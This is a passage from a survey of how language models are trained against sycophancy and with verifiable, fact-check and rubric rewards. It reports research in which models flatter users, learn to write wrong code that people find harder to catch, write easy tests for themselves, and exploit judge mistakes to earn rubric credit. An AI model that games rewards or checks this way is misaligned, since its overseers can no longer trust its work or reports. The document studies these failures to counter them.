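The developer therefore needs to know which training prompts contain a mistake. This is a little easier than knowing the right answer, since someone can know that $300 is wrong without working out that the answer is $320. The developer also needs a way to detect agreement, such as an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a *linear probe*, which calculates a score from a model's internal activity. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often only imply their opinions, and a reply such as "many people work it out that way" may or may not endorse the shopper's sum. The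 model being trained could also learn to agree using wording that the detector misses.

The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. To support the general approach, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The main expected advantage of a minimal penalty, that it would keep more of the other benefits of preference training than a cruder one, remains untested.

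### Scoring resistance to pressure and response to evidence separately

A model that never changes its answer would resist mistaken users but also ignore good arguments. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) therefore require that the model's answer stay the same when the user applies social pressure, such as claiming expertise, and change when the evidence changes.

To train for both, they pair every question with two opposing pieces of evidence. In one version of the shopper's question, the shop's terms could take the second 20% off the reduced price, so she pays $320. In the other, they could take both discounts off the original price, so she pays $300. In both versions, she says she is an accountant and claims the price is $300. A good model tells her $320 under the first terms and $300 under the second, regardless of her profession.

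One of the researchers' questions is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One set of evidence includes a Finnish trial in which recipients stayed in work, and the other includes a study that found a reduction in the labour supply. The user always supports the policy, but applies one of three levels of pressure by speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. Combining these with the two sets of evidence gives six training prompts per question. The researchers used 800 questions, divided equally between mathematics, physics, opinion and political science.

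For each set of evidence, a model first answers without pressure, and this *baseline* answer is the standard for answers given under pressure. A small language model trained for *natural language inference* estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept a question only if its two baselines clearly contradicted each other.

The reward has five terms. The table applies them to three replies to the shopper under the first terms, where the baseline is $320. The probabilities behind the scores are invented, and all terms have equal weight:

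| Term | How it works | "It's $320" | "It's $300" | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 minus the chance that the reply contradicts the baseline | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Context fidelity | Chance that the baseline implies the reply | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Position consistency | Chance that the baseline implies the reply, minus the chance that it contradicts it | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.00 |
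| Factual correctness | Same formula as context fidelity | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | 1 for hedging, plus the chance that the user's opinion implies the reply | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Total | | 3.79 | −1.79 | 0.00 |

Position consistency counts only when the evidence goes against the user, and factual correctness only in mathematics and physics. The researchers needed more than one term because of the evasive reply. It scores almost as well as the right answer on pressure resistance, because it contradicts nothing, but scores lower on all the other terms.

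The model first learned to imitate the baseline answers, then trained on the combined reward with GRPO. In an early attempt, the policy drifted towards very short, evasive replies that all earned about the same reward, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. The researchers fixed this with a minimum length and a stronger KL penalty.

#### What the training achieved

The researchers measured how often models kept their baseline position under pressure on 119 held-out questions. Across seven models, the average rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The gains were small because the models already rarely gave in to this kind of pressure.

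Imitating good answers was not enough, and it made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give in to authority. When a Nobel laureate or similar authority pressed the model on an opinion question, it kept its position 88.7% of the time before training, 74.1% after the imitation stage, and 95.2% after training on the reward.

The most impressive result is on SycophancyEval, which uses forms of pressure that were absent from the training data. When users suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 points in each of five models, but it remained between 53% and 64%. Even before training, the models rarely gave in when users only asked whether the model was sure, so there was little room for improvement.

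Removing one term at a time mostly damaged the behaviour that the term was meant to control. Without the pressure term, for example, answers shifted about five times as much between low and high pressure. This supports the idea that the terms control different behaviours. However, the researchers compared their trained models mainly with the original models, not with models trained on a single score for following the evidence, so it is unclear how much splitting the reward helps.

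There are two reasons to be cautious about the paper's other measurements. In the main text, a high score for context faithfulness is good, but an appendix defines the score differently, so that a high value suggests the model ignores the evidence. The trained Llama 3.1 also has exactly the same four scores on factual questions as on opinion questions, which looks like a copying error.

Mohsin and colleagues report that training didn't help on opinion questions when users stressed their emotional investment, for instance by saying they had argued for a position for three years. It also didn't reduce the models' tendency to accept a question's false premise or endorse a user's questionable conduct. Training had taught the models to resist claims of authority, but these cases require them to challenge something the user takes for granted.

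The reward also has no independent measure of what is right. The factual term compares a reply with the model's own baseline, so if the model misreads the shop's terms and answers $310 without pressure, training will reward it for defending $310. The baseline also follows the evidence in the prompt. In mathematics and physics, two contradictory positions can't both be true unless the evidence changes the facts of the case, as the shop's terms do. If the evidence doesn't change the facts, the reward teaches the model to follow false evidence half the time. The method therefore needs evidence that the developer trusts.

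### Can a model tell its own flattery from honest agreement?

A model can use the same words to confirm $300 as to confirm $320. If it represents the two confirmations differently, a developer might be able to penalize one without the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested for such differences by looking at *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, during three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Most of the tests used simple sums and factual questions that the model had already shown it could answer correctly.

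For each behaviour, they calculated a direction:

direction = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the activation directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Praise had a separate direction throughout. The model seems to represent agreement first and the truth of the claim only in later layers.

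The researchers added multiples of these directions to the activations as the model answered. Adding the false agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the other two behaviours each changed by no more than about 1 point on average. The effects were similar but less cleanly separated in two smaller models. Steering praise in Llama 3.1 8B changed the rate of praise by 39 points, but also changed one of the other behaviours by 8. Steering was still selective, but less so, on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, where the researchers did not check that the model knew the answer.

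These results suggest that a probe in the later layers could be used to penalize sycophantic agreement without penalizing honest agreement, which a flat penalty can't do. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not train a model this way. The probe would depend on the model being able to get the right answer itself, so it couldn't help if the model misunderstood discounts as the shopper did. The findings are also a reason not to use a single score for sycophancy, because a model that has stopped confirming false sums may flatter its users as much as before.

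Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed Google's Gemma 2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, across 948 situations. An AI judge that saw only the text identified the condition 57.8% of the time, while simple probes on the model's activations separated the conditions perfectly. Some of the probes' accuracy may reflect the different instructions, but they still reached 96.7% when the researchers left the instructions out and relied on the situation to create the motive.

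Removing the directions specific to each motive changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%. The three motives also shared a strong common direction. Recognizing a kind of sycophancy inside a model doesn't mean that deleting the corresponding signal will stop it.

### Changing the rater's task

The methods described so far correct the reward without changing the raters' choices. A developer can also try to improve those choices.

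#### Does it help if somebody else wrote the prompt?

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures, based on the second reason, that models should be less sycophantic if the raters didn't write the prompts. When people rate responses to their own prompts, those who stated a mistake are judging corrections of it.

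Using separate raters instead of the user helps more with individual mistakes than with common ones. Suppose a shopper believes that two 20% discounts make 40%, and raters compare a response that confirms this with one that corrects it. People who share her belief prefer the confirmation 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 20% of the time. If shoppers with this belief rate their own conversations, the confirmation wins 70% of comparisons. If separate raters do it and 30% of them share the belief, the confirmation wins only 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%, so training favours the correction. But if 70% of them share it, the confirmation wins 55%, the same split as in the first example, and training favours the confirmation again.

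The researchers did not test this conjecture. It fits the finding that Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement when they made invalid moral claims, but that dataset differs from the others in ways besides who wrote the prompts. Using a separate rater also doesn't address the first reason, since she may choose the kinder reply on the shopper's behalf.

#### Asking whether a response is correct before asking which is better

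Instructions can define what makes a good rating. For example, *Beacon (2025)*, a test of sycophancy, required annotators to reward sound reasoning over polish or tone. But one overall choice doesn't show whether the rater followed the instruction.

A stricter procedure would have the rater mark each response as correct or incorrect before saying which she prefers. The developer could rank the responses by these verdicts and use the preference only to break ties. Suppose each verdict is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent. When only one response is correct, it wins on the verdicts 72% of the time, ties 26% of the time, and loses 2% of the time. If raters prefer the correct response in 45% of the ties, it wins about 84% of comparisons overall, compared with 45% when preference alone decides.

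The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. A rater who believes in the 40% discount will mark $300 correct and $320 incorrect, making both errors at once. She may also be more likely to mark a reply correct because she likes it.

Even careful verdicts on correctness are noisy. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators classified responses to mathematical and medical questions as correct, incorrect or erroneous. On the 38 complete responses, pairs of annotators agreed 77.6% of the time on average. Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. The InstructGPT contractors' 73% agreement on preferences would give a κ of about 0.46 if chance agreement were 50%. The tasks and people differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that correctness may be somewhat easier to agree on than preference. An AI judge agreed with the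 annotators' majority 82.9% of the time, so it could supply verdicts about as consistent as theirs. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because people can make the same mistake.

#### Showing raters critiques or a debate

A rater who can't find the mistake in a response may still recognize it when someone points it out. In a *critique*, a model lists possible faults before the rater decides. For the shopper's false confirmation, the model might write that the second 20% comes off $400, not $500. The rater then has to check only that step. In a long program, a critique could direct her to the line that needs testing.

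Having a critic point out faults to the rater works if checking a fault is easier than finding it. It can fail if the critic invents faults that the rater can't rule out, or misses the real fault and leaves the rater too confident in the response. The critic also needs its own reward, and rewarding it for sounding convincing would recreate the original problem in its critiques.

*Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the rater two opposing arguments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* mentions it among the methods that might avoid inheriting raters' biases. One copy of a model might defend $300 and another $320, each trying to expose the other's errors. The copy defending $320 could ask which price the second discount applies to, and the other copy would find it hard to defend $300 after answering. Wen and colleagues' readers, by contrast,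 saw only the model's argument for its own answer, with nobody to point out an invented quotation.

Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood to the particular rater judging the debate. This is plausible when the dispute is over a sum or a quotation from a text she can consult, but less plausible when the decisive point takes years of training to understand or the more fluent debater is defending the wrong answer.

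Neither method changes the choice of a rater who knows that $300 is wrong but prefers the kinder reply, so both would work best if raters were also asked separately whether each answer is correct. To measure the benefit, a developer could have raters judge answers already known to be right or wrong, with and without help. Some of the critiques in the test should be wrong, because otherwise a rater who simply obeys the critic would look accurate.

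### What is left for questions of value or taste?

Some choices between responses have nothing to do with correctness. Lambert describes a user who is panicking about a presentation. One reply bluntly tells her to practise and stop overthinking, and the other acknowledges her stress before suggesting one quick rehearsal. Both give reasonable advice, and her preference is good evidence of which is better for her, so approval is a suitable signal here. There is no false claim for a penalty on agreement to correct.

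Many conversations combine the two kinds of question. The shopper can decide for herself whether to spend her money on a washing machine or a holiday, but the price is a matter of fact. A developer can let raters choose between warm and curt replies while scoring accuracy separately, so that a pleasant tone can't compensate for a wrong price. Weighting the two scores requires a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how much warmth is worth a small inaccuracy.

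Rewarding resistance to pressure works better for opinions than the agreement penalty does, because it compares the model's answers with each other. It can require the model to give a student and a Nobel laureate the same assessment of a basic income without anyone having to decide which assessment is right. But what a user says about her own tastes is evidence rather than pressure, so if the shopper says she values a quiet machine above a cheap one, the model is right to change its recommendation.

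This boundary is hard to draw in Mohsin and colleagues' training data. Their agreement penalty treats phrases such as "the evidence is mixed" as hedging, and the reward favours a firm position based on whichever evidence the prompt contains. That makes sense for an arithmetic question, but on basic income, where people disagree about what matters as well as what the studies found, it may train the model not to give the fairest answer.

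## When can tests, fact checks and rubrics take the rater's place?

The shopper's sum has a right answer, so scoring the replies doesn't require anyone's opinion. A short program can read the price in each reply and award 1 for $320 and 0 for anything else, even if the shopper would prefer to hear $300. This score is a verifiable reward, and developers call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For tasks without a single right answer, they have tried looser checks, such as searching the web for each claim in a reply or having an AI judge apply a rubric.

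### Reinforcing the answers that pass

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program, rather than an AI judge, scores the model's replies. A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the shopper, one giving the correct answer of $320 and three giving $300. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct reply a signal of +1.73 and each wrong reply −0.58. Training then makes the correct reply more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Once three replies in four are correct, each correct reply gets only +0.58, while the wrong one gets −1.73.

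If all the replies to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group's average and the policy learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need questions that the policy answers correctly only some of the time. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 replies has only about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. At a 20% success rate, the chance is 97%.

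Lambert's slides for the talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) trace the method's history. The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3 in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular in 2025. In Tülu 3, RLVR was a short final stage with about 10,000 prompts, after the model had been trained to imitate roughly a million examples and had learned from a million preference comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 had already shown in 2024 that such models keep improving with more reinforcement learning, and that each doubling of computing power brings a similar gain.

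Developers have since moved more of their computing power to this stage. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and the model was still improving when its developers had to stop training. By 2026, the focus had moved to agents and tasks with many turns.

### What if the test is wrong?

Verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as exact in contrast to the learned approximation in RLHF, are exact only about what the program checks. Suppose the person who wrote the answer key thought the discount was 40% and recorded $300. Of the same four replies, the three wrong ones would now get +0.58 each and the correct one would get −1.73. A wrong key penalizes the correct reply every time, whereas a careless rater would sometimes choose it by chance.

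Tests of computer programs can accept a faulty program because no test covers the case in which it fails. Wen and colleagues rewarded programming models for passing only the two easiest tests, and the models learned to write wrong programs that people found harder to catch. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, the model wrote the tests itself and learned to make them easy.

Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring a particular error message not specified in the task. Only programs that happen to use that message then receive a reward, so training teaches the policy to guess the tests' unstated requirements.

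In mathematics, faulty reasoning can pass a check on the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes adding criteria that penalize such reasoning as one remedy.

Better results after training don't prove that the check was sound. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially despite a spurious reward.

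### Checking the facts in a long answer

A biography or an explanation of a disease may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Training on mathematics and code doesn't necessarily make such answers more accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models. On average, a web search supported 44.7% of the claims in answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the figure was 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models did worse because their reinforcement learning focused on logical tasks and not on factual accuracy, though the models differ in other ways too.

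Researchers built a reward from VeriScore, an existing fact-checking method. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, the system searches Google for evidence on each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The original software took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Running many steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

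Their reward for an answer is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W,

where T is the number of claims and F the number with support. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality.

The detail term is meant to stop answers from scoring highest by saying little. Suppose a cautious answer makes five claims, all supported, and a fuller one makes 45, of which 36 are supported. On precision alone, the cautious answer scores higher, 0.83 to 0.78. Adding the detail term, with natural logarithms and λ at 0.1, puts the fuller answer ahead, 1.14 to 1.01. With λ at 0.01, the cautious answer stays ahead, 0.85 to 0.82.

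A policy can also exploit a reward for detail by adding true statements that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct statements about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on about 4,000 questions, after a first stage of imitation, and tested several versions of the reward on six sets of questions:

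| Reward | Claims with support | Number of supported claims per answer | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and AI judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

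The version with the highest precision was the least helpful, because its answers contained more general statements that were true but irrelevant. Rewarding precision alone didn't make answers less detailed in this experiment. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, since an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5. The researchers chose the version with precision and the AI judge as their main model, so their main result doesn't use the detail term.

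The term that kept answers relevant is a form of per-response approval, with an AI judge as the rater. Its weight of 0.1 limits how much a pleasing answer can gain from it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines the two kinds of signal, scoring answers with a list of facts prepared in advance, a reward model trained on preferences, and a length penalty.

The improvement from 45% to 68% is large, but nearly a third of the claims still lacked support. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and for the final evaluation, so the policy is less likely to have just learned one checker's quirks. But both checkers follow the same procedure, and no person verified the results, partly because human checking costs an estimated $4 per answer. A search can also fail to find evidence for a true claim, and checking claims one at a time would miss answers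 that mislead with true statements (paltering).

### Turning an expert's answer into a checklist

An answer about medical treatment needs the right facts, but it also needs sensible priorities and warnings. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own rubric. They used about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones. For each, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, which it labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. An AI judge then decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was

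total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

The weights were 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends all 780 at once, would meet one essential and one important criterion. It would score 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, even though its advice could harm the patient.

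In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall than adding up fixed weights. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a generic rubric with criteria such as conciseness and correct information.

#### How much do rubrics help?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than training on the same judge's ratings without a rubric. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test. The researchers didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences, so the study doesn't show whether rubrics work better than ordinary RLHF.

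A smaller experiment varied what the judge had to work with. The table shows the resulting HealthBench scores:

| What the judge used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Question and response only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. Rubrics that an AI model derived from good answers worked about as well as rubrics written by people, so an expert who has already written a good answer may not have to write a rubric too.

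HealthBench also uses rubrics, and in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and testing. A policy that had learned which responses GPT-4o-mini scores highly would therefore do well even if its medical answers had not improved. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but is better evidence of improvement, because its multiple-choice questions have definite correct answers.

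Rubrics can also supplement checks against a known right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

### How models exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the improvement under rubric rewards is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then scored the same responses with the same rubrics.

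Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in the medical runs, all three panel members rejected 39% of these criteria at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Before the policy was trained, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly accepted only about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones, according to the panel's majority vote. The later shares are much higher because they cover only newly credited criteria, and because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, even by mistake. As the policy runs out of criteria it can properly satisfy, more of its new credit has to come from the judge's mistakes.

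The researchers sorted more than 53,000 such mistakes into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, gave credit for something the response only implied, or gave credit for a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point. As an example of the first group, one important criterion in the bicarbonate rubric asks for the steps of the calculation and a note about the lower safe dose. A judge that accepted the calculation alone would raise the dangerous response's score from 0.32 to 0.45. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes.

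#### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

A more accurate judge didn't solve the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it didn't. When the panel rated responses on seven-point scales without the rubric, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

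The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list what a response should contain. In a sample of 500 questions, such criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that required checking a claim's truth or leaving something out made up 8.6%. A rubric can list facts to include, but it can't anticipate every false or irrelevant sentence a response might add. Training raised the share of content criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly lowered the share they met of the other kind. Responses also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

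This makes the HealthBench gains harder to interpret, because a model can score higher on a checklist while its answers get worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. The panel's overall verdicts are also a kind of approval, and here they revealed faults that the itemized scores missed. But all the evidence comes from AI judges, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once. They present the link between one-sided rubrics and worse answers as a correlation.

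Rubrics can also ask for the wrong thing outright, as when Meta's rubrics for supportiveness and similar values raised inappropriate agreement.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that developers could use to decide when to stop training, without needing a stronger judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrowed while training was working and was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

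In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge, which let them observe when a policy began to exploit each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the policy never trains on quite the same criteria twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. Repairing rubrics is better suited to missing penalties, since leaving out criteria at random can't add a penalty that nobody wrote.

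### Does training on checkable tasks reduce sycophancy elsewhere?

A policy that has learned to give the right price might be expected to resist a shopper who insists on the wrong one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. Two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, finish with an RLVR stage. The table shows their sycophancy scores before and after it:

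| Test | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them when giving advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Sycophancy didn't fall noticeably on any test, and OLMo 3 became considerably more likely to share users' opinions. That increase is one result from one small model, and comparing models before and after a training stage can't show whether the reward, the choice of prompts or something else about the stage caused it.

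*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 by raising 11 kinds of objection to factual answers it had got right. The model gave in 12% of the time after the imitation stage, 32% after preference training, and about 32% again after RLVR. Preference training had a smaller effect on Yang and colleagues' test of objections, where it raised the score by only about 3 points. The simulated users in that test made four increasingly elaborate objections, so the models may already have been giving in so often before preference training that the score had little room to rise.

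The increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found didn't require a rater who liked agreement. For nearly half of the preference data, the developers treated the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. Almost none of the conversations included a user correcting a fact, but the large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the policy picked up the tendency. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the labels. Removing raters therefore doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

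Much of the tendency toward sycophancy is present even earlier. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models that had only learned to imitate good answers already scored at least 85% as high on sycophancy as the final model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that models give weight to a claim in the prompt even before this stage, and that the habit of giving up their own answer when a user objects appears in later training. Yao and colleagues didn't test models that reason before answering, which receive the most RLVR.

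It isn't surprising that RLVR didn't reduce sycophancy, because when a mathematics problem contains no opinion from the user, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model would have resisted pressure from the user. To train resistance, a developer could take problems whose answer is $320 and add "I think it's $300" to some prompts and "I think it's $320" to others. Agreement would then earn a reward only when the user was right. This resembles Mohsin and colleagues' method, but uses an independent answer key instead of the model's own earlier answer. It would still be unclear whether the model would also resist pressure when asked about a quarrel between sisters, which has no answer key.

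### Which tasks have a reliable check, and what do people still decide?

| Task | Available check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and exam questions | Comparison with a known answer | An error in the key, or faulty reasoning |
| Programs | Automatic tests | Cases that no test covers |
| Forecasts of dated events | The outcome | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Long factual answers | A search for each claim | Omissions, irrelevance and misleading true statements |
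| Medical or scientific explanations | A rubric and an AI judge | Faults the rubric doesn't list |
| Personal advice, taste and style | None that is reliable | – |

The first three rows don't need a rater for each response if someone has checked the key or the tests. In the next two, an AI judge still interprets the evidence or the criteria and applies its own point of view to every response. For the last row, people's preferences are still the best available evidence, although they can also reward flattery in personal advice.

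Even with a reliable check, people decide what counts as passing. A programmer chooses which cases to test, and those she leaves out don't affect the reward. In fact checking, someone must decide which sources to trust. A Google search may be good enough for the year of a battle, but a search about a new drug could return its manufacturer's advertising.

Whoever writes a rubric must also decide how much each item matters. If the safe dose in the bicarbonate rubric had a weight of 5 instead of 1, the dangerous response would score 0.18 instead of 0.32. A developer could also give any response with an unsafe dose a zero, whatever else it got right. That decision requires medical knowledge, but it also depends on how much harm the developer will tolerate in exchange for a fuller explanation. A doctor can read the rubric and object to the weights before training begins, which she can't do with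 a reward model fitted to thousands of unexplained choices.

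## Do these signals depend less on any single rater?

If one doctor writes the rubrics for a whole training set, she has more influence on the model than any of InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had. A training signal can therefore still depend on particular people even if it uses fewer ratings, or none.

A tired rater may choose $300 for the shopper's washing machine on Monday and $320 on Tuesday. This is *noise*, and another rater probably won't slip on the same question. But if the raters all come from a group in which most people add discounts together, a second rater is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, because the group has a *shared bias*. An AI judge may be consistent and still make the same mistake in all of the million responses it scores. If a developer uses that judge everywhere, the developer has no other verdict to compare against and find the mistake.

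### How much do extra raters help?

Suppose each rater gives a response the right score plus an error. The errors all have the same variance σ², which measures how widely they spread around their average. The correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If a developer averages the scores of k raters, then

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

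This comes from adding up the k raters' variances and the covariance ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of raters, then dividing by k². Adding raters shrinks only the second term. The table shows how much of a single rater's error variance remains:

| Number of raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
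| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% | 60% |

When the correlation between raters (ρ) is 0.3, averaging five raters' ratings leaves 44% of the variance of a single rater's, and adding more raters cannot reduce it below 30%. Five raters therefore reduce variance as much as about 2.3 independent raters would, and even an unlimited number would match only about 3.3.

Choosing raters who make different mistakes can help more than adding raters of the same kind. Suppose raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each of two groups but none between the groups. Averaging ten raters from one group leaves 37% of a single rater's error variance, while averaging five from each group leaves 22%.

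Even this doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. The formula describes how errors vary around their average, so it doesn't include the average error itself. If that average is b, the expected squared error of the pooled score is

b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Suppose raters overrate agreeable replies by half a point on average, σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.3. Five raters have an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.44 = 0.69. An unlimited crowd reduces this to 0.55, which still includes the 0.25 from the shared bias. The GPT-4o update drew on clicks from many users, but their number did not protect against a liking for flattery that many of them shared.

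Majority voting can strengthen a shared mistake. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of preferring the confirmation of $300, that response wins the majority 59% of the time with five raters and about 84% of the time with 101.

### How often do raters disagree?

People don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A person with a fixed preference who departed from it at random in one choice out of five would also repeat her choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement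 between raters may be noise in each rater's own choices.

Agreement between raters varies with the task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (κ of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three raters agreed on 57.6% of pairwise choices on average, and one pair of raters agreed no more often than expected by chance.

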